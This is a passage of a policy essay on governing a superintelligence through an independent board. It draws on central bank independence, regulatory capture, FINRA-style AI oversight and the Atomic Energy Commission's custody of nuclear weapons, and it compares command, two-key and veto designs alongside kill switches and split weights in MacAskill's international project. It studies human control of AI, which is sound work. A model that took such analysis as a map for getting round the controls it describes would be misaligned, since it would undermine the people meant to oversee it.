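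Congress responded in 2010 by requiring the Treasury secretary's approval for the Fed's emergency lending programmes. This was in effect a written override for one kind of decision, and it led to an open disagreement in 2020. That March, Congress provided $454 billion, mainly to absorb losses on the Fed's pandemic lending. On 19 November, after President Trump had lost the election, Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend several of the programmes beyond the end of the year and asked for the unused money back. The Fed said publicly that it would prefer to keep all the programmes, but it returned the money.

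Mnuchin said the programmes had done their job, while critics accused him of limiting the next administration's options. Because his letter and the Fed's reply were public, people could judge for themselves. If the Fed had let the programmes lapse after a private phone call, hardly anyone would have known that it disagreed.

In a security crisis the model board and the president would also have to work together, since the president would control the diplomats, intelligence services and troops. After a few days of joint meetings, even the board members might not be sure whether they had agreed with a plan or given in to it.

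### Powell and Warsh

In his second term, Trump has pressured the Fed far more openly than Nixon did. He called its chair, Jerome Powell, a "stubborn mule" for cutting interest rates too slowly, according to CBS News' *Trump picks Kevin Warsh to chair Federal Reserve amid pressure campaign*. When a governor resigned in 2025, Trump filled the seat with a White House economist, Stephen Miran, who three times cast the only vote for larger cuts, as KIOS's *Trump taps Kevin Warsh to lead the Federal Reserve* (2026) reports. In January 2026, Powell disclosed that the Justice Department had served subpoenas on the Fed over a costly renovation of its headquarters. Powell called the criminal investigation a pretext for forcing rates down, and the White House said that Trump had not ordered it.

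At the end of that month Trump nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to succeed Powell. A few weeks earlier Trump had posted that "Anyone who disagrees with me will never be the Fed chairman!", as quoted in AP's *Warsh's challenge* (2026). Warsh took over in late May, and Trump predicted that rates would fall "very quickly". Instead, the Fed left them unchanged in June and raised them in September for the first time in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). Trump blamed Warsh's colleagues, whom he called "hostile" and "partisan".

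On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, the committee held rates at 3.75% to 4%. Lisa Cook, the governor whom Trump has been trying to dismiss, was one of two members who wanted another rise. Warsh said he had not heard any mention of politics in two days of meetings, according to Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this, but ten of the twelve voting members supported the decision. The Republicans then lost control of Congress, partly because of high prices.

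A White House committee has scheduled a closed hearing on Cook's removal for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). The committee is an attempt to give her the notice and the chance to reply that the Supreme Court required. Its three members are all officials in Trump's administration, and one is his chief economic adviser. Cook's lawyer wrote in November that she would not attend because the panel appeared to be a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

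On 3 December Trump said that Warsh had called that morning to praise the economy, and added that rates should come down. The two have spoken several times since May. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that the earlier calls Trump revealed do not appear in the calendars the Fed publishes for Warsh, whereas Powell disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and described what they discussed. Even so, the Fed is expected to raise rates again at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

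Some observers suspect a less visible form of cooperation. Warsh wants a new accord between the Fed and the Treasury, modelled on the one of 1951, according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026). Brooks (2026), in *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape*, argues that the two bodies are already managing long-term interest rates together. Rates on long-term government bonds jumped after Warsh sounded relaxed about inflation in July, and the Treasury announced an unusual plan to buy back bonds. Brooks thinks Warsh's tougher speech of 28 August was also meant to hold those rates down. But Warsh might have given the same speech simply because he was worried about inflation.

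Open pressure has so far failed to bring rates down in 2026, although nobody knows whether they would have risen sooner without it. This is partly because of the Fed's protections, which have kept Trump from replacing enough members. Inflation of around 3.7%, which is unpopular with voters, also helped the Fed resist. Reuters reports that investors' doubts about Warsh's independence pushed him towards a harder line too. The model board would have no inflation figure or bond market to help it resist. It would also have seven voters rather than twelve, so a president who won over four of them in private might meet no resistance.

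### How common pressure is

Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched regular country reports on 118 central banks for signs of government pressure. In an average year from 2010 to 2018, about 10% of the banks reportedly faced pressure. In data through early 2019, 39% reportedly faced it at least once, and in more than 90% of cases the government wanted looser monetary policy. In the first quarter of 2019, 14% of the banks reportedly faced pressure, the highest share in the series.

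Overall, banks with strong legal independence faced reported pressure about as often as banks with weak independence, though in poorer countries stronger legal independence was associated with slightly less pressure. Pressure was associated with higher inflation, while legal independence was not. Inflation may cause some of this pressure, since a bank fighting high inflation raises interest rates, which annoys the government. Governments applied pressure less often where elections were competitive and other institutions could check the executive.

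A count of reports also misses banks that give way before anyone leans on them, as Lohmann's banker does.

Judging by Binder's results, a carefully worded statute will probably not stop presidents from pressuring the model board's members. If anything, presidents would try harder than they do with central banks, because they would have more to gain. Competitive elections and a strong legislature seem to offer more protection than the statute does, at least until a president can use the system.

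### Whether to publish the override

Governments will put pressure on an independent board even if they have no lawful way to overrule it. Whether giving them a lawful, public override helps depends on what they would otherwise do. Suppose the harm to the president is 1 from a private telephone call to a compliant chair, 5 from a published directive, and 50 from sending soldiers to the data centre.

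If board members yield to a call from the president, a clause allowing published directives changes nothing, because calling is easier. The clause may even mislead people, who could take the lack of directives as proof that the board is independent. If the members will not yield, a president without the clause must accept the board's decision in a disagreement worth 20, but sends soldiers in one worth 100. With the clause, the president issues a directive in both cases, or the board concedes to avoid one. The clause therefore weakens the board in serious disputes but makes a violent struggle over a superintelligence less likely, which is probably a good trade given how badly such a struggle could end.

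The clause would work better if private pressure were harder to hide. The statute could require both the president and the members to disclose every contact, and penalize omissions. Warsh's published calendars show how easily a weaker rule fails. The board's record of its instructions could also list any directive behind them, but it would not include private conversations between the president and the chair.

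In a war, publication would have to wait, because a directive to attack an enemy's radar cannot appear in an official gazette on the morning of the attack. A few legislators could see it at once and the public some weeks later. But delay reduces the political risk of an override. A president who issued one in October and had to publish it in December would face no embarrassment before a November election.

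An expiry date gives less protection here than it does in Britain or Canada, since a few days of command might be enough to do something permanent. The statute would therefore have to limit what a directive can order, as well as how long it lasts. It might let the government postpone one of the board's instructions or order defensive steps that the board could later reverse, but require a vote of the legislature for an attack on another country. If an emergency seemed to require more, the president would again have to choose between accepting the board's refusal and sending the soldiers.

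## Capture by industry, government or the board's own profession

Capture means steering an agency away from the public interest, towards the interests of a group it deals with or of the government of the day. A president does not need to send soldiers if the board's members already want what the president wants, and a company could profit just as quietly from a friendly board. People often allege capture after a regulator fails, but it is hard to prove.

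### What would count as proof

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries mostly want the state to protect them from new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new major carrier since 1938. Stigler thought oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner.

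He tested the idea on the weight limits that 48 states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long and so trucks competed less with trains, and where the roads were good. These three factors explained half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored the railroads more blatantly, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. However, a legislator who cared only about road damage would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the railroads' interests were not the only influence on the limits.

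Stigler also thought one could infer the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners almost always succeeds. To show capture, they require a falsifiable account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. Few cases meet this standard. Their closest candidate is airline regulation, and they have doubts even about that.

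They also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains from the agency but less than it should, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no agency or an entirely new one. It can be hard to establish whether even the industry has gained. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* describes a hypothetical industry whose lobbying cuts the cost of new rules from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry does better than it would have without lobbying, but worse than it would have with no rules at all.

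Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the aims of a statute could stand in for the public interest. That would work poorly for the model board. Suppose its mandate were to prevent irreversible harm, and it used the system to cripple a company's foreign rival. If the members said the rival's technology was dangerous, a critic would struggle to show they had departed from the mandate.

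### Money and future jobs

Bribery is the crudest form of capture, but a well-paid job after leaving office can serve the same purpose and is usually legal. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviews models with a legislature, an agency and a firm. The agency learns something the legislature does not know, such as how low the firm's costs are, and the firm will pay to keep it secret. Suppose the secret is worth $10 million to the firm, but each dollar the firm spends is worth only 50 cents to the official because the payment has to be disguised. The legislature can then keep the official honest by offering $5 million for disclosure, or it can make the secret less valuable, for instance by giving the agency less discretion over prices.

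Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, looked for signs of such bargains in a large sample of public CVs, tracing moves between private firms and the federal and state agencies that regulate American banks. More regulators left for the private sector during periods of intense enforcement, whereas one would expect fewer to leave at those times if they earned jobs by going easy on banks. More people also joined the agencies during those periods, and they outnumbered those who left.

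Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulatory jobs serve partly as training for jobs in banking. Stricter and more complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks. A regulator hoping for a bank job might therefore favour complex rules rather than lenient ones, and complex rules could also hurt the public. The study relies on data about workers moving between jobs, which cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a future employer.

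It also found that more regulators leave for the private sector during booms, and that agencies have had growing trouble keeping staff, especially the most educated. An agency can therefore lose its best people just when banks are taking the most risk. A public body that employed AI engineers might lose its best people in the same way during an AI boom.

Protection from politicians may even make future employers more important to board members. According to ProMarket, Orkun Saka, Yuemei Ji and Clément Minaudier find that political leaders facing term limits are much more likely to respond to a financial crisis with reforms that favour banks over the public. This happens more often in countries where people commonly move between politics and finance. Members of the model board serve a single term, so they have no reappointment to seek, but a member who takes office at 45 would leave at 59,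 with time for another career.

### Reliance on the industry's information

Regulators also depend on firms for information. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) shows how this dependence can go wrong, and how hard it is to distinguish capture from error. SVB failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review based on the Fed's records and interviews with its staff.

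The bank had tripled in size in two years and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In 2022 its own model showed that it had breached its limits on interest-rate risk. In response, the bank changed the model's assumptions, and Fed supervisors continued to rate its handling of that risk as satisfactory.

The poor supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) looks mostly like error rather than capture. When SVB failed, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and an agency that wanted to protect it would hardly have issued so many. The supervisors underestimated the main danger and were slow to act on the problems they did find. Banning supervisors from taking jobs at banks would not have made them act faster.

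Other parts of the review describe something closer to capture. A 2018 law loosened the rules for banks of SVB's size, and the Fed loosened them further than the law required. Staff told the reviewers of pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress for looser rules in 2015 and sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed until the day his bank failed.

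Becker clearly meant to change policy. But the directors of a Reserve Bank do not supervise banks. Legislators from both parties voted for the law, some probably because they thought the old rules were too heavy. Barr, a Biden appointee, was also judging policies adopted under his Trump-appointed predecessor, which gave him some reason to emphasize them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, capture is a plausible explanation for the looser rules but a poor one for most of the supervisors' mistakes.

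### A shared outlook

Officials may also serve an industry without being offered anything, because they have come to think like the people in it. The lawyer James Kwak calls this cultural capture. According to ProMarket's summary of his account, regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially.

In 2009 the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed the staff and found that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. One said that capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. This evidence is vivid, but it comes from people explaining a disaster in hindsight. Fear of a boss is also different from sympathy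 with a bank, although both would make an examiner keep quiet.

Christopher Adolph has the best statistical evidence on how central bankers' outlook affects policy. *Paper Autonomy, Private Ambition* (Adolph 2003) compares the career histories of central bankers in twenty rich democracies with inflation over half a century. *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (Adolph 2013) extends the work to dozens of central banks in rich and poor countries. Boards with many former financiers delivered lower inflation. A central bank's policy therefore still depends on whom politicians appoint, even if the law protects the bank from them.

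Adolph offers two explanations. A career in finance may teach people to fear inflation, or central bankers who want another job in finance may fight inflation to please future employers. These are hard to tell apart because people tend to return to the sector they worked in before joining the central bank. The results do not prove capture in either case, because they do not show that the financial sector arranged the appointments, and low inflation may be what the public wants. A former financier may also be the kind of conservative central banker that Rogoff recommends.

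Experts can also narrow a debate before anyone lobbies. According to ProMarket, Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown call it "ideological capture" when experts define which goals and values a regulator may consider. They studied this in American competition policy by surveying antitrust lawyers and the public. Their definition makes "capture" much broader, since it can occur without any action by industry, but the danger is real for a board of specialists.

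### Who would sit on the model board

The model board's members and engineers would probably come from the few firms able to build such a system. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that expertise in testing the most advanced models has increasingly moved into private companies. The board would have to rely on these people to explain what the system can do and how to word an instruction. It could make them sell their shares in their old companies, but that would not change their friendships or opinions.

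Board members from the AI profession would bring opinions about some of the board's most important decisions. Some who have spent twenty years building AI may sincerely believe that moving faster will save lives. Others may have left a company because they thought it reckless. If the president chose all seven members from one of these camps, the board might treat a disputed value judgment as a technical fact. Adding people from outside the profession would help, though they would find it hard to argue with a colleague who understood the system much better.

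Capturing the board would also be worth far more than capturing any regulator. If one instruction were worth $100 billion to a company, the company could pay four members $1 billion each and keep 96% of the gain, while a member paid $1 million a year would earn $14 million in a full term. The legislature could not match such bribes with salaries, so it would have to rely on detecting bribery and on forbidding some of the most profitable instructions.

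Stigler's theory suggests that the company would want protection from rivals even more than money. It might persuade the board that other advanced systems threatened the country and that the superintelligence should disable them. Weak capture of an ordinary regulator may raise prices for years and still leave the public better off than with no agency. But one instruction from a captured board to the superintelligence could shut out every rival at once, leaving the public worse off than if the board had never existed.

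A government can capture the board in the same ways. It can offer members their next jobs, and its intelligence services would supply much of what the board knew about foreign threats. Former generals on the board might see a crisis as the army does. A president who gained a sympathetic majority this way would not need to dismiss members or pressure them publicly.

### The argument over a FINRA for AI

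In July 2026 these worries shaped an American argument about who should pay for testing AI models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokers and oversees them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Its board would include independent experts, but industry would provide most of its money because talent and computing power are expensive.

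Days later, news emerged that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body reporting to the SEC. The plan would give AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards, according to Claims Journal, and did not settle who would pay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day.

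The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body funded by AI companies could ever tell them to stop. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but fund the writing of safety standards only from neutral sources.

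FINRA's record gives the critics some support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy SLCG of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". In the first year FINRA applied the label to nobody, though SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. A former head of enforcement has said that FINRA's fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. This suggests leniency, but it doesn't show that the brokers caused it. SLCG also advises firms that bring lawsuits over securities, so it is not neutral.

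Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, worries more about the government. He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*, any new federal AI agency would answer to the White House. That includes the Treasury's version of FINRA, which he says by September was to report to a Treasury official.

His model is international accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up its own committee in London to write standards, and the committee ran like a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. A new board took over in 2001, and its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

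The precedent is encouraging, though it took almost thirty years and pressure from a powerful regulator to separate the accounting board from the profession. Accounting standards also acquire legal force when governments adopt them. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that under American law the president may be unable to dismiss a private board, but courts do not let the board's rules bind anyone until a government agency approves them. A president who controls that agency can therefore block the rules. Moving the model board into a private foundation would raise the same problem. If officials had to approve its instructions, the president would regain much of the control that the move was meant to prevent. Without that requirement, a private group would command the system.

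### Remedies

A ban on industry jobs is the obvious remedy for capture by future employers. Sheila Bair, who ran the US bank deposit insurer during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, PBS reports. Fed governors face a much weaker rule. For two years after leaving, they may not work for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and those who complete their terms are exempt.

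The economists Alessandro De Chiara and Marco Schwarz find in a model that a blanket ban on regulators joining firms they oversaw is usually less efficient than one that depends on what the regulator reported. For instance, an official who had exposed a firm's problems might be free to work there, while one who had praised it might not. Such a rule would be hard to apply to the board, because many of its decisions would be secret and a member could vote against a company on ten small matters to help it on a large one.

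A lifetime ban, with full salary for life as compensation, would be affordable for seven members. Extending it to 2,000 engineers at $1 million a year each, roughly what Thomas thinks good ones cost, would bring the bill to $2 billion a year. They would all also depend on the state for their income, and a government could threaten to cut that income unless the law protected it as firmly as it protects judges' salaries.

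Rotation involves a similar trade-off, because moving engineers to new work every few years would stop them from growing too close to a supplier, but they would take their knowledge with them. Thomas would bring in company engineers on temporary assignments to keep the staff up to date, but those engineers would also bring their employers' views. Shutting companies out completely would leave the agency less informed, because groups that hope to influence an agency have a reason to give it information. This is a good reason to let companies present evidence to the model board, but not to let their employees draft its instructions.

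A board with mixed membership sets one interest against another, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members may develop their own conflicts of interest, so that the board's priorities gradually drift. Under Thomas's plan, new independent governors would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents. The industry would respect governors chosen this way, but with ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate who seemed too strict.

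If the model board had two members from industry, two from government and three from elsewhere, industry and government together would have the four votes needed to issue an instruction. They might often agree, for example on disabling a foreign competitor. A rule requiring at least two votes from the other three would stop them from issuing instructions alone, provided those three were really independent.

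Barring everyone with industry ties would give the government more influence over who served. Kahn reports that in 2026 the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the federal centre that tests AI models because he had once worked for Anthropic. A rule against conflicts of interest might also have ruled him out, but it would give a president a respectable reason to exclude people who had worked for a company the White House disliked. Candidates with no industry experience would come largely from universities, the national laboratories, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. If they resembled Adolph's central bankers, many would expect to return to those employers, most of which depend on government money.

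The board could avoid depending on government or industry for its budget by funding itself from the system's earnings, much as the Fed funds itself from the interest on its securities. But its members would then have a reason to favor customers who could pay, and to put a bank's work ahead of medical research.

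## Dividing custody, veto and command

The model board has sole command, so a company that captured it could use everything the system can do. If instructions also needed the president's approval, the company would have to win over the president too. Sharing authority with an elected president would also partly answer the complaint that nobody elected the board. But the board and the president could disagree, and a country under attack may not have time for them to settle it.

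### Four roles for a board

Under full command, the board alone instructs the system, as the model board does. The president can make requests, but they have no effect unless the board agrees.

Under joint authorisation, an instruction takes effect only once the president and the board have both approved it. Either of them can propose one.

If the board has only a veto, the president instructs the system and the board has a fixed time to reject each instruction. The board cannot issue instructions. If it doesn't respond in time, the instruction goes ahead, whereas under joint authorisation an instruction is blocked unless the board approves it.

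If the board has only custody, it guards and runs the machines but must relay every genuine instruction from the president to them. It may check whether the president sent an instruction, but not whether the instruction is wise.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States once gave an independent board custody of its most powerful weapons. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission whose members served staggered five-year terms. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds that protected FTC commissioners until 2026. Congress had rejected a rival bill that would have let serving military officers sit on the commission.

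The commission owned the country's fissionable material, and at the end of 1946 it took over the army's stock of bombs. But the president decided how much material the commission produced each year and could order it to deliver bombs to the armed forces. If the army or navy objected to a commission action, their secretaries could appeal to the president, whose decision was final. The commissioners had much the same job protection as the model board's members, but they had only custody of the weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2018), in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, points out that the Act contained no rule on who could order the use of a bomb.

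In April 1947 the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Harry Truman that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The armed forces still wanted custody, arguing that they might need the bombs at short notice and that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. General Kenneth Nichols added in a 1948 memorandum that a function with "two masters" might not be carried out, because of confusion rather than neglect. Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain.

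The dispute reached Truman on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. He had sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs were still in America. James Forrestal, the defense secretary, asked for custody of the whole stockpile, and all the service chiefs supported him. The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's notes, *Meeting with the President* (1948). Lilienthal told Truman that the question concerned him as the nation's chief magistrate, not only as commander of its armed forces. The air force secretary then compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves by listening to customers' complaints. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) quotes Truman's answer from Lilienthal's diary: "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon."

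Truman refused Forrestal's request. In his formal reply he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement and the state of the world. That September he tacitly approved a policy paper that left the decision to use the bomb to the president.

The commission already relied on the military to carry out its custody of the bombs. Around 1950, one of its main storage sites had eleven commission employees and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs under the commission's supervision.

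That summer Truman let the armed forces store bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers, while the commission kept the cores in the United States. On 6 April 1951 he approved the first transfer of cores, which went to Guam in June. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, found out about the request, called the White House and learned that Truman had already decided. A paper attached to the White House's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) quotes Dean's view that the transfer ended the commission's civilian responsibility for part of the country's war reserve.

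Dwight Eisenhower went much further. In 1953 he gave the armed forces enough cores to match the bomb casings they already had at locations under full American control. Two years later he ruled that the commission should keep custody of bombs above 600 kilotons, even on military bases and ships. The commission sent civilian custodians to live alongside the bombs. This proved so awkward at sea that in 1956 the commission began appointing the ships' own captains as its custodians, and it soon did the same with the commanders of air bases. Congress had created the commission to keep the bombs in civilian hands, but military officers now had custody of them on its behalf.

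A practice alert in June 1955 also counted against the commission, because it revealed serious delays in handing over bombs. The following spring Eisenhower agreed that all the finished weapons the commission still held would pass to the armed forces automatically if a senior commander declared a defence emergency. According to the paper that Belk sent to Bundy, the commission made no concerted effort to insist on civilian control after that.

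In 1959 Eisenhower transferred the large bombs on bases and ships as well. By 1966 the commission was due to keep custody of about 1,800 weapons, about 6% of the stockpile, all at military storage sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up custody of these too, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

### What custody prevented, and why it ended

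The commission never stopped a president from moving or using a bomb, because it had no right to. It could, however, keep complete bombs away from the armed forces until a president asked for them. This had some value, because in May 1948 the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorise the use of atomic bombs themselves. But no general is known to have planned an unauthorised attack, and Truman was so reluctant to use the bomb again that he might well have refrained no matter who was guarding it.

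Wellerstein (2012) makes a broader claim for civilian custody in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*. He suspects that if Truman and Lilienthal had not treated the bomb as special, a more cavalier attitude might have led to disaster in Europe or Asia. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about wars that did not happen. The July meeting offers some support, since Truman heard a case against the service chiefs from someone who did not work for them. An adviser without custody could have made the same case, though perhaps with less authority.

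Wellerstein gives three connected reasons for the loss of civilian custody. The Soviet bomb and the worsening Cold War made speed seem more important, later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal had, and weapon designs changed. A civilian could keep the removable core of an early bomb in a separate building, but later designs sealed the core inside. Wellerstein notes that engineers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority. By the 1960s, according to the Defense Department's history, the time for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes.

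Civilian custody ended easily because each step needed only an order from the president, and Congress never had to vote on it. A legislature that gave a board custody of a superintelligence could require a new law for any transfer, which might at least force an open debate.

It would also have to say where custody ends. In 1960 American officials wanted allied fighters in Europe to wait on alert with American nuclear weapons attached. Their rule was that nobody should be able to get at a weapon without permission except by force. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that an American guard could satisfy this rule while the aircraft was on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". Senator Clinton Anderson thought that the United States gave up exclusive custody as soon as the weapon was on the aircraft. The same question arises whenever someone copies a superintelligence onto the army's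 computers. If the copy can run without further action from the board, guarding the original does not stop the army from using the copy.

### Two keys

Joint authorisation lets fewer bad orders through but blocks more good ones. Suppose the president and the board each wrongly approve 10% of bad orders and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, they both approve a bad order 1% of the time (10% × 10%) and a good order 81% of the time (90% × 90%). Joint authorisation therefore blocks 19% of good orders, compared with 10% if either decided alone.

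A second key stops nine more of every hundred bad orders than a single decision-maker would, but it also blocks nine more of every hundred good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful bad orders are. If one order in a hundred is bad, the second key is worthwhile only if a bad order that gets through does more than 99 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. An unjustified attack on another country might well do that much harm, but a badly chosen research project would not, which is a reason to require two keys for attacks and only one for research.

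A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake, because on a board of seven it takes four people to block a good order or pass a bad one. If each member independently makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, at least four are wrong only about 0.3% of the time. With two keys, one person can block a good order. Adding the president's key helps mainly because the president and the board want different things, so a bribe or a grudge that sways one may not sway the other.

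These calculations are weakest in assuming that the president and the board judge each order independently. Suppose that half the time both follow a briefing from the system, which is wrong in 10% of cases. Bad orders then get through 5.5% of the time rather than 1%, while the share of good orders blocked falls from 19% to 14.5%. If they always follow the briefing, both figures are 10% and the second key has no effect.

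The president and the board would probably rely most on the system's briefing for the orders that most need checking, such as a strike to prevent an attack that only the system can foresee. Separate analysts for each would make more mistakes than the system, but at least they would make different ones.

A veto has the same effect as a second key only if the board answers in time. Suppose it cannot answer one order in five because an enemy has disabled its communications. Under joint authorisation those orders fail, so only 0.8% of bad orders get through, but the country loses 35% of its good ones. With a veto, those orders go ahead if the president approves them, so 2.8% of bad orders get through and the country loses 17% of its good ones. An enemy can therefore paralyse a system that needs both keys by cutting off the board. Under a veto, the president gains from cutting off the board because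 he or she can then act without its check.

### A refusal during a cyberattack

At 2:00 one afternoon, an attack shuts down several hospitals and part of the electricity grid. The president blames a foreign government and orders the system to black out that country's capital. At 2:20, the board meets by video and votes four to three to refuse, because the majority thinks somebody else may be responsible.

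| Role of the board | Who prevails | How soon | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | The board | At once | Follows the board's existing instructions |
| Joint authorisation | The board | At once | Takes only the steps that both have approved |
| Veto, with a 30-minute limit | The board, if its refusal arrives by 2:30 | Within 30 minutes | Prepares the blackout but waits |
| Custody only | The president | Once the board's staff confirm the order is genuine | Carries out the blackout |

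A board with full command can keep the system out of the conflict but not the country, because the president still has bombers. If the law provides for a published override, the president can use that instead. Without one, bombing the power stations may look like the only way to respond, and the board's refusal might then cause more deaths than the blackout would have.

Under joint authorisation, the law must also specify who can stop an operation. Suppose the board approves the blackout at 2:05 and changes its mind at 2:20. If stopping requires both the president and the board, the president can continue the attack alone. If either can stop any operation, either could also stop the system from protecting the hospitals. A sensible rule would let either of them halt an attack but require both to halt a defence.

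Under that rule, someone has to decide what counts as an attack. The president might call the blackout defensive because the hackers' computers run on the capital's electricity. If the system decides, it is choosing whose instructions to follow. The law could instead treat an operation as an attack whenever the president or the board calls it one, but then the board could obstruct a real defence by calling it an attack.

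The timing of a veto matters more than the vote itself. A president who expects a refusal could send the order at 3:00 in the morning, or send forty orders together. The board's refusal might also arrive at 2:31, when half the city is already dark. The law should say that a late veto stops the rest of the operation, though it cannot undo the harm already done. Thirty minutes would also be far too long to wait before blocking the original attack, so the president would need authority to order listed defensive steps immediately.

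A board with only custody has no lawful way to refuse an order. The commission's custodians were in a similar position under a 1960 procedure, which required them to release their weapons when the site's military commander presented a signed certificate with the right code word. They checked the code word but had no say in whether to go to war. The board could disobey by cutting the power to the machines, but this would also stop whatever the system was doing to defend the hospitals. If the president could send instructions directly to the system, the board might not learn of the blackout until the news reported it.

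Each of these answers requires the system to have a ranking of its commanders before the crisis begins. If the law said that the latest order prevails, the president and the board could keep countermanding each other.

### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes dividing control among countries rather than between a president and a board. His plan for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would get votes according to how much they invest. The United States would have 52%, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions would include what values and limits to build into the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).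 These decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, according to the plan's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

Without the second condition, the agreement of six of the nine founders, the United States could end up making major decisions alone. The other eight founders together have 15% of the shares, and 10% are for countries that have agreed not to build rival systems. Companies and further countries can buy the remaining 23%, but companies get no vote. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, which would be enough if the second condition didn't apply. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves that condition out.

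MacAskill adds physical controls in case the United States ignores the voting rules. Half of the computing power would be on American soil and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require six founders to agree.

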